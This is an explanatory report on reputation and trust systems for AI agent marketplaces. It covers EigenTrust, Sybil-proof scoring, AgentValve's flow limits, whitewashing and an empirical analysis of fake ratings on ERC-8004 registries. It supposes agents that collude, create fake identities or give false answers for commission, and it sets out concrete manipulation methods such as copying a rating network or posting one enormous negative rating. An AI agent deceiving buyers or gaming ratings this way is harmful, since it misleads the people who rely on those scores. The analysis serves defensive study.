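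With a = 0, no score leaves the colluding pair. Agents 1 and 2 lose a fifth of their combined score every two rounds, so the pair ends up with all of it. With a = 0.5, the pair ends up with an eighth of the total, but agent 1 scores 0.63, mostly because p assigns weight to it. A larger a protects better against collusion but gives the agents' actual experience less influence.

These scores are shares of a fixed total. Agent 1's 0.41 isn't the probability that it gives a good answer, so a router can't compare it with the hospital's threshold of 0.8. The research agent can use EigenTrust to rank the available suppliers, but not to determine whether the best one is good enough.

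### The file-sharing simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks, most of which had 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious ones. When 40 per cent of peers were malicious and colluded, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake if users chose sources at random, compared with about 10 per cent if they used EigenTrust. Some of the remaining fakes were honest mistakes, since good peers returned a bad file 5 per cent of the time. EigenTrust needed the pre-trusted peers, because without them attackers could greatly raise their scores by colluding.

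In a network of 53 good and 20 malicious peers, the attackers did the most damage when half of their files were authentic, which made 28 per cent of all downloads fake. Attackers did better still when some supplied only good files and used the reputation this earned to vouch for others that supplied only fakes. With 500 good uploads, this team caused about 5,000 fake downloads, against about 2,500 for attackers that each mixed good files with bad.

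When peers always downloaded from the peer with the highest score, almost all requests went to one peer, a different one in each run. Kamvar and colleagues instead chose sources with probability proportional to their scores, with a 10 per cent chance of picking a peer whose score was zero. This spread the load and gave newcomers a chance to be chosen, without increasing the number of fake downloads.

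The results are encouraging for file-sharing networks as they were in 2003, but the research agent's problem is harder. A user who downloaded a fake file found out quickly, whereas the hospital may not find out for two years. Kamvar and colleagues also state that EigenTrust doesn't address a peer that sends one infected file in every hundred and is otherwise honest. C is in much the same position, since it can profit from a single false answer about its battery.

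### One score for everyone, or one for each agent

EigenTrust gives each agent one global score, which all the others use. A registry can compute it once, and a newcomer with no experience can use it. But F may serve the hospital badly and everyone else well, so F's global score could mislead the hospital. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that an agent could mix the global score with its own trust shares. With equal weights, agent 1 in the example would score agent 2 at 0.53 and agent 4 at 0.07, instead of using their global scores of 0.26 and 0.15.

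An agent can go further and put itself in p, so that all trust starts from its own experience. The table shows how the scores in the four-agent example change with p when the ratings and a = 0.2 stay the same.

| Where p places its trust | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Colluding pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on agent 1 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| All on agent 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
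| All on agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Half on agent 1, half on agent 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Equally on all four | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The last two rows are averages of the scores from the individual standpoints. A global score is therefore not a neutral alternative to personal ones, because whoever chooses p decides whose standpoint counts.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest pre-trusting the designers and earliest members of a network, who have the least reason to wreck it. They warn that no pre-trusted peer must belong to a malicious group, and they leave methods of choosing these peers to later research. TrustRank, an algorithm for web pages described in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026), relies on people to pick a small set of trusted pages. *The Trust Fabric* (2025), a proposal for networks of AI agents,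 allows the starting trust to be equal for all agents or specific to the application. *EigenBench* (2025), which has language models judge one another, runs EigenTrust from equal starting scores with no pre-trusted set. Every model there gives some trust to every other, so no group can accumulate all of it, but the resulting scores depend entirely on the models' own judgements.

None of these arrangements suits rival developers well. The designers and earliest members of their network would be competitors, each with a reason to nominate its own agents or its customers' agents. If they compromised by accepting one nominee from each side, and one side was colluding, the colluding pair would hold two-thirds of all trust, as in the fourth row of the table. Equal starting trust does about as badly, and it also rewards whoever registers the most agents. Kamvar and colleagues note that pre-trusted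 peers can stay anonymous, since only they need to know their status. Secrecy might protect them from bribery, but it would prevent rivals from checking the choice.

It is probably more workable for each principal to choose its own trusted set. The hospital could name a testing laboratory and two suppliers that it audits. The research agent would have to collect other agents' ratings and run the calculation itself, and a hospital with no such contacts would have no trusted set to start from. But a colluding group could gain trust only by winning over agents that the hospital's chosen set trusts directly or indirectly.

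### When agents provably learn whom to trust

EigenTrust always produces scores, but they may favour the wrong agents. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, honest agents end up judging everyone correctly. The paper studies networks in which information may flow in only one direction. The research agent faces this situation if it has to send hospital data to an agent that never sends anything back. It can't observe that agent's conduct, so it must rely on other agents.

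In their model, each agent is permanently either legitimate or malicious. Whenever agent i receives a message from agent j, it also gets a noisy signal between 0 and 1 about j's trustworthiness. Agent i subtracts 1/2 from each signal, adds up the results and trusts j as long as the total is not negative. For an agent that it can't observe, i averages the opinions of the senders it currently trusts, and it repeats this every round. The proof requires that:

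- information can travel from any legitimate agent to any other through legitimate agents alone;
- at least one legitimate agent receives messages from each malicious agent;
- the signals are independent over time, and average above 1/2 for every legitimate sender and below 1/2 for every malicious one, with the same average within each class.

With probability 1, there is then a time after which every legitimate agent classifies all the others correctly, even without an honest majority. The running totals drift up for legitimate senders and down for malicious ones, so direct judgements eventually become and stay correct. From then on, legitimate agents ignore the malicious ones, and the false opinions already in circulation fade as each round of averaging brings in more of the direct observers' correct judgements.

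This can be slow. If the signals average 0.6 for legitimate senders and 0.4 for malicious ones, the bound on the chance of misjudging a given sender falls to 1 per cent after about 230 messages. Opinions then have to spread. If no legitimate agent listens to more than four others, the theorem's limit is 34 more rounds when any agent can reach any other in two steps, and about 1,700 when it takes four. These are worst-case bounds, and a typical network would probably be faster.

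This result depends mostly on the trust signal. In physical systems, agents can extract such a signal from the channel that carries the message, whatever the message contains. A buyer of data has no obvious equivalent except checking answers later. The proof also doesn't cover an agent like C, which may mislead only when it benefits from doing so.

### A protocol that uses both kinds of score

*Deliberative Curation*, the protocol for shared knowledge bases, combines a Beta score with EigenTrust. Agents vote on whether to accept a contribution, and agent i's vote has the weight

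wᵢ = γrᵢ + (1 − γ)tᵢ,

where rᵢ is its Beta score, tᵢ is its EigenTrust score and γ sets the balance. The protocol caps the weight and also gives it a minimum, at which newcomers start. Agents earn one another's trust by agreeing in past reviews, and the pre-trusted set might consist of agents that the administrators endorse. Here, at least, an operator exists who can make that choice.

The formula combines two scores that are on different scales. A good Beta score might be 0.8, but EigenTrust scores add up to 1, so they average 0.01 among 100 agents. With γ at one half, an agent with a Beta score of 0.8 and an average EigenTrust score would get about 1 per cent of its voting weight from EigenTrust. EigenTrust scores would hardly matter unless an implementation rescaled them.

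Steven Johnson, who designed the protocol, simulated it with 100 agents and measured the share of accepted contributions that were good. When 40 per cent of agents were honest, this share was 82.6 per cent, compared with 79.4 per cent without reputation weights. When 25 per cent were honest, it was 80.7 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent. Johnson removed both kinds of reputation together, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from EigenTrust. Hiding votes until everyone had voted made a larger difference, of more than 8 percentage points in both cases.

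The simulated agents gained reputation mostly by voting with the weighted majority. Johnson acknowledges that the argument that honest agents come out ahead is circular, since it assumes they already hold most of the voting weight. He also replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, where X users rate one another's fact-checks. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched the platform's decision 99.5 per cent of the time, against 98.0 per cent for a simple majority. On notes with more than 200 ratings, it matched 95.0 per cent of the time, against 98.2 per cent for a simple majority. This suggests that reputation weights help most when ratings are scarce, although the raters were people and the test measured agreement with the platform rather than truth.

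### A good source can be a poor judge

EigenTrust uses one number for both the quality of an agent's files and the credibility of its ratings. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by arguing that peers who supply honest files are also likely to rate others honestly. But in their own simulation of divided labour, peers with flawless files vouched for peers that supplied only fakes. Akgün and colleagues assume the same link in their model, where anyone who passes the direct test also reports honestly.

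The link can fail even when every agent is honest. Suppose 95 of E's 100 answers about batteries were right, but only four of its eight recommendations of other suppliers turned out well. E may have excellent records of its own and no way of checking anyone else's. If the research agent bases its referral trust in E on the battery answers, F gets a rating of 0.83, above the hospital's threshold. If it bases that trust on E's recommendations, F gets 0.64. The 95 right answers are evidence that E's own data is good, but not that it can judge other suppliers.

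*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* therefore treats a chain as valid only if the last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. The subject must also match, as it must for direct trust. *TrustFlow* (2026), a reputation system for AI agents, gives each agent scores across topics and lets trust pass between agents only where the topic fits.

Each of these distinctions leaves less evidence for each trust estimate. The research agent can check E's judgment only on suppliers that E has rated and that the research agent already knows or later tries, and it needs several such cases on the same subject. If they share three suppliers and E was right about all of them, the referral trust in E has a belief of 0.6, and E's glowing report raises the research agent's trust in F only from 0.5 to 0.71.

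## Can fake identities and collusion be stopped from buying trust?

The reports from E and G lifted F above the hospital's threshold because the research agent treated E and G as independent witnesses. If F's developer ran both agents, the research agent would have accepted F on the word of F's own developer. *Sybil identities* are identities that one party controls and passes off as independent agents. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities.

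### Why an outsider can't count the parties

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguishes an *entity*, the party behind a message, from an *identity*, the name or key it presents. An outsider sees only identities. To tell whether two identities belong to different entities, the outsider can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of identities it has already accepted. Douceur argues that without the agency, the other two methods fail in any large network.

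A test can show that two identities belong to different entities only if it demands something one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time an ordinary machine needs for one. The weakest legitimate member must be able to pass, so an entity with ten times that member's resources can pass as ten members. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or one entity could pass it repeatedly under different names, using the same computers.

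Vouching makes matters worse. Suppose a network admits any newcomer for whom three members vouch. A company with the resources of four ordinary members can pass the test under three names, then use those three identities to vouch for an unlimited number of others. If members don't coordinate the timing of their tests, even a company with minimal resources can get many identities accepted. In a network with 300 honest members, it can present a different identity to each separate group of three at a different time and end up with 100 accepted identities.

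Douceur opens by quoting Judith Donath, who studies online communities, as saying that people can have as many electronic personas as they have "time and energy to create". Someone posing as twenty customers once had to write all their messages, but a language model can now do it. A new agent identity often needs only a cryptographic key and an entry in a registry. Registering one costs about 3 to 13 cents at the prices given in *AgentValve*, a proposed payment protocol for AI agents (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). Tests that keep programs out of websites don't help when the honest members are also programs. Tests of computing power also work poorly, because a large developer may have thousands of times the resources of a start-up.

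Douceur also warns that some systems depend on an authority without acknowledging it. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses. Agents that find each other through Agent Cards at fixed web addresses similarly rely on the sellers of domain names, and one developer can buy hundreds of domains.

### Copying the whole network

An operator that can't keep fake identities out might still hope to calculate scores that they don't affect. A reputation function takes the network of ratings and gives each identity a score. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of these functions can't keep fake identities from affecting the scores. Traupman, a computer scientist, describes a function as symmetric if its scores don't depend on how the nodes are labeled. Such a function uses only the pattern of ratings and treats all identities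 alike.

The lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) state the theorem that no symmetric function is rank-Sybil-proof. A function is rank-Sybil-proof if no agent can use extra identities to catch up with an agent that ranked above it. The theorem excludes trivial functions, such as one that gives everyone the same score.

The proof works by copying the network. In the EigenTrust example, four agents had equal starting trust, and agent 2 came last with 0.17 while agent 3 came first with 0.33. Now agent 2 creates four new identities and has them rate one another exactly as the original four do. The two networks are identical, so a symmetric function must give agent 3 and its copy the same score, which is 0.17 each. Agent 2 owns every identity in the copied network, so its best identity has moved from last place to joint first.

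The same argument applies to any symmetric function that ranks one agent above another, not only to EigenTrust. The lower-ranked agent can copy the whole network with fake identities, including a twin of the higher-ranked agent that it controls. To do this, it only needs to know the ratings, which a public registry displays. Loiseau's slides also give a stronger result, that every symmetric function fails in some network even when the attacker can add only one identity.

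Copying the network stops working if all trust starts from one fixed agent, agent 1. The copy then gets a score of zero because no genuine agent has rated anyone in it. The theorem doesn't apply here because the scores depend on which node is agent 1, so the function is no longer symmetric.

To prevent gains from fake identities and collusion, a function with a fixed standpoint must also stop trust from building up as it circulates within a group. EigenTrust's colluding pair held a third of all trust even when agent 1 was the only starting point, and agent 3 could have invented agent 4.

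PathRank, one of the functions in Loiseau's slides, ranks each agent by its shortest path from the standpoint, counting stronger links as shorter. All paths to an agent's fake identities run through the links that genuine agents gave that agent, so a fake can't be closer to the standpoint than the agent already was. The slides describe PathRank as rank-Sybil-proof.

*Maximum flow* treats links as pipes with limited capacity and scores an agent by how much trust can flow to it at once from the standpoint. An agent can't raise its own score by adding identities, but it can lower a competitor's. Suppose the standpoint is the research agent, which extends 5 units of trust to C and 3 to D, and C extends 4 to D. Then 5 units can reach C and 7 can reach D. If C splits into one identity that receives trust and another that gives it, with no link between them, trust can no longer flow through C to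 D. D's score drops to 3, and C ranks first with 5. PathRank avoids this problem because an agent on the shortest path to a competitor already ranks above it.

### Limiting the trust that can flow into a group

Advogato, a community site that Raph Levien launched in 1999 for free-software developers, used maximum flow to decide which accounts to accept. Members certified one another, and trust started from a few seed accounts. Each account had a capacity, which was larger closer to the seeds. An account used one unit of its capacity to be accepted and could pass the rest to accounts it had certified.

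An honest member with a capacity of 5 who certified an attacker by mistake could therefore let in at most four bad accounts, however many the attacker created. The total number of bad accounts admitted depended on how many honest members made such mistakes and how close those members were to the seeds. Advogato's method didn't measure character or competence. Some users complained when controversial people gained posting rights, although real members had certified them.

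AgentValve applies the same principle to payments. Each link has a monetary capacity, and an agent can pay a stranger only through one or more chains of links with enough free capacity. Suppose the research agent extends $30 of trust to E and $25 to G. E extends $10 to C's agent, and G extends $10 to another agent that C's developer runs. The developer also runs fifty more agents, all of which extend $1,000 to one another, and no other honest agent has a link to any of the developer's agents.

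Every chain from the research agent into the group crosses either E's link or G's. These two links form a *cut* with a total capacity of $20. Honest agents can therefore have at most $20 at risk in the group at any moment, and this limit holds even if the developer adds 10,000 identities or raises the internal links to a million dollars.

If the research agent pays $12 to one of these agents, the payment could use $10 of capacity on E's link and $2 on G's. The protocol transfers the money and reserves that capacity, which leaves $8 for everyone else's payments to the group. Without reservations, ten fakes could each have a maximum flow of $20, and buyers who checked them one at a time could lose $200. Sybil-proof scores therefore don't guarantee a small loss. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* examines how much an attacker benefits from its fakes and proposes stronger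 requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

The research agent then gives feedback on the purchase:

- If it is negative, the $12 of capacity disappears for good and the cut shrinks to $8.
- If it is neutral, the protocol releases the capacity and the cut returns to $20.
- If it is positive, the protocol releases the capacity and also creates a direct link of $12 from the research agent to the seller, so the cut grows to $32.

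Positive feedback lets good sellers win more business, but a patient attacker can use it too. If the research agent next spent the full $32 with the same seller and was satisfied, the cut would grow to $64. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers exposure at one moment, not total loss over time.

Malicious buyers are a separate danger. Each complaint destroys capacity on every link in the chain, so a developer could use complaints to damage the trust that competitors' sales depend on. AgentValve limits chain length and requires buyers to build up access by paying honest sellers. If chains have at most ten links, attackers can destroy at most nine dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar they have paid to honest sellers. Attackers may recover part of that dollar, because a refund doesn't cancel the access that the payment created.

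### AgentValve's tests and assumptions

Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 nodes and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They marked five regions as dishonest and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each. They compared AgentValve with policies that set an agent's payment limit by the number or total value of its good ratings. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes under those policies, but stayed at the capacity of the links into the region under AgentValve.

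This result follows almost directly from the setup, because the researchers kept the links into each region fixed and calibrated the other policies to give a single identity the same limit as AgentValve. The test shows that the software enforces the bound under heavy load, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could win links from honest agents, which determines the size of the bound.

The tests are more informative about how much the limits on chains hinder honest users. Out of 100 sampled payments in the Ethereum network, 44 were impossible under any limits because the links between buyer and seller had too little capacity. With AgentValve, 50 payments went through when it allowed eight chains of up to ten links each, and 13 when it allowed only one chain of two links. Longer chains help honest buyers, but they also let malicious buyers do more damage.

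In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, all sampled payments went through under the higher limits. Zhang and colleagues expect real networks to become denser as the market grows. That may happen among regular trading partners, but competitors have less reason to extend credit to each other's agents.

The protocol also needs a set of honest *TrustRoots*, the accounts from which trust starts. Rival developers would find it as hard to agree on these as on EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers. A new seller can get capacity from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity, so a developer that wants $50 of starting capacity pays $50 whether it uses one identity or fifty.

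Timing is a worse problem for the hospital. If a buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, the protocol counts this as neutral feedback and restores the capacity. With a one-month deadline, C's group could sell $20 of false battery data every month for two years, or $480 in total, before the hospital discovered the first error. A later deadline would reduce these losses but tie up honest sellers' capacity for longer.

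AgentValve also limits only what buyers pay. A false answer that costs $1 could lead the hospital to buy thousands of dollars' worth of bad batteries. To use AgentValve for data, agents would have to set the capacities by the damage bad data could do, which is much harder to estimate than its price.

### The cost of cheap pseudonyms

When identities are easy to create, an agent can also escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new one. This is *whitewashing*, which an eCampusOntario textbook, following Friedman and Resnick, describes as a drawback of easily created pseudonyms. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) examines how a community can sustain cooperation when anyone can do this.

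Loiseau's slides show the problem with a simple game. Agents meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and its victim loses 1. Everyone cooperates with agents in good standing but not with known cheats.

An agent that cheats once gains 1 now but gives up 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, the future loss is worth δ/(1 − δ), which outweighs the gain when δ is above one half. But if the agent can return as a trusted newcomer after each cheat, it earns 2 in every round and loses nothing.

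An entry fee restores the deterrent. With δ = 0.9, a fee of about 1.11, paid when the cheat returns in the next round, would cancel the gain. The community could instead make newcomers pay their dues, as Friedman and Resnick call it. Established members cheat each newcomer once, and the newcomer must accept it. The newcomer loses 1 instead of earning 1, so returning under a new name lowers the cheat's payoff by 2. This deters cheating whenever δ is above one half.

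Distrusting newcomers also hurts the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick proved that the resulting loss of cooperation is largely unavoidable. In a large population where players sometimes make mistakes and can change identity freely, no equilibrium supports much more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept poor treatment at first. Entry fees let members trust newcomers at once, but they keep out honest participants who expect to earn little.

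If identities are free, a bad rating also can't keep an agent below a newcomer's score. An agent whose Beta score has fallen to 0.3 can register again and start at 0.5.

Free identities also undermine Thompson sampling, which tries the partner with the highest random draw. If one developer registers 100 new agents, their highest draw exceeds 0.95 more than 99 per cent of the time, so the research agent would almost always choose one of them over a supplier that is right nine times out of ten. The agent should therefore ration its trials by developer or recommender rather than by identity.

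Friedman and Resnick also proposed giving each participant one free identity that it can't replace. This again requires Douceur's trusted agency, to check that nobody gets two. For AI agents, the participant could be the developer, identified by its company registration. A developer can set up another company, but that takes more time and money than generating a key.

### Honest outsiders can look like fakes

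Some defences try to detect fake identities from the pattern of links in the network. They assume that an attacker can create any number of links among its own identities but can get only a few from honest members. The fakes should then form a cluster with few links to the rest of the network.

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post, Gummadi and Mislove, 2010) compared several of these methods and found that, despite their apparent differences, they all ranked identities by how well connected each was to a trusted starting node. In effect, the methods detected the community around that node. Ordinary community-detection algorithms, though not designed to find fakes, could do a similar job.

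Suppose 40 honest battery laboratories in another country mostly rate one another and have only two links to the hospital's usual suppliers. An attacker creates 40 identities with the same pattern of internal ratings and gets two links to those suppliers. A method that looks only at links can't tell the groups apart, so it will either reject the laboratories or accept the fakes. The attacker can also do better by seeking links close to the trusted node. Viswanath and colleagues found that networks with pronounced communities are more vulnerable for these reasons.

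Networks of rival developers' agents probably have such communities, since each developer's customers and partners deal mostly with one another. AgentValve doesn't have to label anyone as fake, but it would still give the laboratories and the attacker the same limit if their incoming links had the same capacity. To earn more links, the laboratories would need evidence from outside the network, such as an audit or a successful trial on a low-risk question.

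### When collusion defeats inference

An operator might try to infer from the ratings themselves who is lying. Manoel and Vicente (2012), in *Statistical mechanics of reputation systems in autonomous networks*, used methods from physics to find out when this is possible. In their model, each agent i is either reliable (rᵢ = 1) or unreliable (rᵢ = −1), and its rating of agent j is

Jᵢⱼ = ξᵢⱼrᵢrⱼ.

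A fraction q of agents are reliable. Without noise, reliable agents rate everyone truthfully, while unreliable agents praise one another and slander the reliable ones. The noise term ξᵢⱼ is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise.

Without noise, the ratings divide the agents into two camps, with praise within each camp and criticism between them. Swapping the labels "reliable" and "unreliable" for everyone would leave every rating unchanged, because a rating depends only on whether the two agents share a label. An observer can therefore tell from the ratings which agents belong together, but needs other information, such as a belief that most agents are reliable, to tell which camp is the reliable one.

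Noise can make a simple majority vote less accurate than trusting everyone. Suppose 70 per cent of agents are reliable, noise flips 20 per cent of ratings and each agent has three raters. A rating is then correct with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and a majority of three is correct 68 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for an observer who trusts everyone.

Manoel and Vicente got better results with *belief propagation*, an algorithm in which the estimate for each agent depends on the estimates for its raters. The algorithm updates all the estimates repeatedly until they settle. In simulations with 100 agents and three raters each, it made considerably fewer errors than the majority vote, even with a lot of noise.

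When half of the agents are unreliable and each agent has three raters, no algorithm can use the ratings to tell the camps apart unless p is above about 0.853. Below that, noise overwhelms the pattern before it can spread through the network. More ratings lower the threshold, which satisfies (c − 1)(2p − 1)² = 1 for c raters per agent. With ten raters, it falls to about 0.67.

Belief propagation also needs reasonable assumptions about p and q. If it assumes that ratings are much more accurate than they are, it can enter what physicists call a mixed phase, in which many conflicting solutions fit the ratings almost equally well and the algorithm may not settle on a good one. Manoel and Vicente found the same problem when some agents gave random ratings and the algorithm didn't account for them.

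Fake identities can do more damage than noise because they change q. Suppose 60 of 100 agents are reliable. If the unreliable camp adds 40 identities, only 43 per cent are reliable, and an algorithm that assumes an honest majority will pick the wrong camp.

The model also makes the observer's task easier by assuming that unreliable agents always invert the truth. An observer that has identified them can learn from them by believing the opposite of what they report. C might rate honestly until it stands to earn a commission, which would make it harder to detect and less useful once detected.

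If ratings had no noise and connected all the agents, the hospital would need to know only one honest agent to identify the honest camp. With noise, inferences from that agent become less reliable as the chain of ratings gets longer. If noise leaves each rating unchanged 90 per cent of the time, an inference along a single chain of five ratings is correct only 66 per cent of the time, so the hospital would need several trusted agents in different parts of the network.

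## How have open rating registries for AI agents worked in practice?

ERC-8004, the proposed standard for agent registries, went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a few days later. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, so its entries are open to all and can't be quietly deleted. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. Their data cover the first 15 weeks of a registry in which almost anyone can rate anyone.

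### What ERC-8004 records

The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, where the developer describes the agent and lists the addresses of its services. Each identity is a transferable token, so D could sell a well-rated identity along with its ratings.

Each rating in the Reputation Registry contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a positive or negative value, and two free-text tags that name what the reviewer measured, such as uptime. The reviewer can link to a longer file with evidence, such as the task it gave the agent or proof of payment, and can later withdraw the rating, though the entry stays visible. Anyone can post a reply. The registry rejects ratings only from the agent's registered owner and from accounts that the owner has authorised to run it, so an owner can still rate its own agent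 by opening a new account.

The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat a computation with a deposit at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that the agent did it correctly. Such checks would be the strongest evidence in the system, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of the registry on the three chains.

ERC-8004 deliberately leaves it to others to compute reputation scores, define most tags and check that reviewers have used the agents they rate. The registry has a function that returns an agent's mean rating, but the caller must supply a list of reviewers to include. The designers warn in the specification that averaging over all reviewers invites Sybil attacks, and they expect separate services to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

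### Many registrations, few working agents

By 13 May the three chains had 173,473 registered agents. About 12,000 of them had a valid registration file that declared at least one service (3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base). Fewer may have worked, since a developer can declare a service that doesn't respond. About 49,000 agents, nearly all on BSC, shared one description of a trading agent.

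*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) gives a similar picture of the first day from separate data. It follows the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all of which appeared within eight hours of the launch. About ten weeks later, 2,144 of them had a link to a registration file, but Liu could retrieve and read the files of only 72. One address had written 645 of the 980 ratings the 10,000 agents had received.

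Ownership is also concentrated. On Ethereum, 1 per cent of accounts held 58.5 per cent of the agents. This could mean that a few parties were posing as many, but some large holders were platforms that register agents for their users. One account on Base transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. Reserving an identity before the agent is ready is also legitimate.

At the end of the study, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file. Some may have been reachable through a platform that already knew their addresses. For the rest, it isn't clear what the reviewers could have used.

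### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before anyone can rely on it. They mostly apply these conditions to the mean over all reviewers and tags, which fails all four. That mean is the crudest way to read the registry.

An average of ratings is meaningful only if they all measure the same thing on the same scale. Suppose D's agent has three ratings: 90 out of 100 for accuracy, 4 out of 5 for helpfulness, and $1,600 for revenue. Their mean is 565. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. Such values are easy to spot and make up less than 1 per cent of the ratings on that chain. Mixed scales below 100 do more harm, because 4 out of 5 looks like a very low score out of 100.

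A router can avoid some of this by averaging only ratings with the same tag, as the designers intended. But even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. Among 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", the median was 4 and a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

If scores reflected an agent's quality, agents that scored high on one chain should tend to score high on another. For 159 agents that declared identities on both BSC and Base, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it may seem, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to correlate, and nobody had verified that the paired identities belonged to the same agent.

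A usable score must also be robust, meaning that a few hostile ratings can't move it far. The mean fails here because the registry accepts almost any number. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants to change the mean to T. The existing ratings add up to nm, and after one more rating the total has to be (n + 1)T. A single rating of

x = (n + 1)T − nm

is therefore enough. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to 0. Additional honest ratings only increase the size of the number that the attacker has to enter, and the registry allows values up to 10³⁸.

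If the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, one rating of 0 would lower this agent's mean only to 99.8. But most agents have far fewer ratings. Rated agents averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. If an agent had four ratings of 100, a single 0 would lower its mean to 80. Using the median instead of the mean would protect an agent with four such ratings from one bad rating, but not from an attacker who posted five.

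The third condition is that ratings are *grounded*, meaning tied to evidence that the rated interaction took place. On each chain, between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

Reviewers might have used the agents without attaching evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also searched for x402 payments, which software uses to pay for web requests in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever made such a payment to anyone, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings.

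This rules out an x402 payment behind most ratings, but the reviewers may still have used the agents. They could have paid in another way or from another account, and some services are free. A monitoring service that checks whether an agent responds has no reason to buy anything, and "liveness" and "reachable" were common tags on Ethereum. Such a rating would be of little use to the hospital, though, because it wants to know whether D's battery figures are accurate, and a reviewer can find that out only by getting figures from D.

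Finally, manipulating a score should cost more than the manipulator can gain. A reviewer pays only the transaction fee, which had a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. On each chain, the median agent needed only one top rating to raise its mean to 90. Among Base agents with traceable payments, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of a rating on that chain.

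These figures show that manipulating ratings is cheap, but not yet that it is profitable. An attacker gains only if buyers choose agents by their average rating, and payment records can't show whether they did. Few people would attack an agent that has earned only 70 cents. If agents began to route valuable work by these scores, attackers could gain more while a rating would cost the same.

### Reviewers who share a source of money

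A new blockchain account normally needs some of the chain's currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it a first payment. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first payment back through earlier accounts. When several reviewers' trails led to the same source, they flagged those reviewers as Sybils. They didn't count smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as sources, because unrelated people may receive money through the same one. The table gives the results.

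| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row follows the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4 per cent for the same quantity.

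Some of the groups were almost certainly under common control. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of the accounts made another transaction after that. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three-quarters of all ratings on that chain.

A shared source of money is weaker evidence of Sybils when nothing else links the reviewers. Customers of a cryptocurrency exchange often receive their first funds from the same account, which is usually an ordinary user address, so excluding smart contracts doesn't filter it out. Tracing payments back through several steps makes such coincidences more likely. The method can also miss real Sybils. The operator of the 80 accounts on Base paid them through a smart contract, which the method excludes, and the researchers found that group through a separate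 investigation. An attacker could also fund each account from a different source. Xiong and colleagues give no error rate for the flags, so the percentages in the table could be too high or too low.

On Base, only 770 ratings declared proof of payment, and the researchers flagged 713 of them (92.6 per cent), the same share as among ratings with no evidence. They conclude that a declared proof doesn't help a reader judge whether a rating is genuine, since the registry doesn't check it. Yet 669 of the 770 ratings cited a specific payment number that matched a real payment, almost always into an account that one marketplace uses to hold buyers' money until a job is done. At least 612 ratings by flagged reviewers therefore cited a real payment. The data don't show whether these reviewers paid their own agents, copied the numbers of other people's payments, or were real customers whose accounts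 had a common funder.

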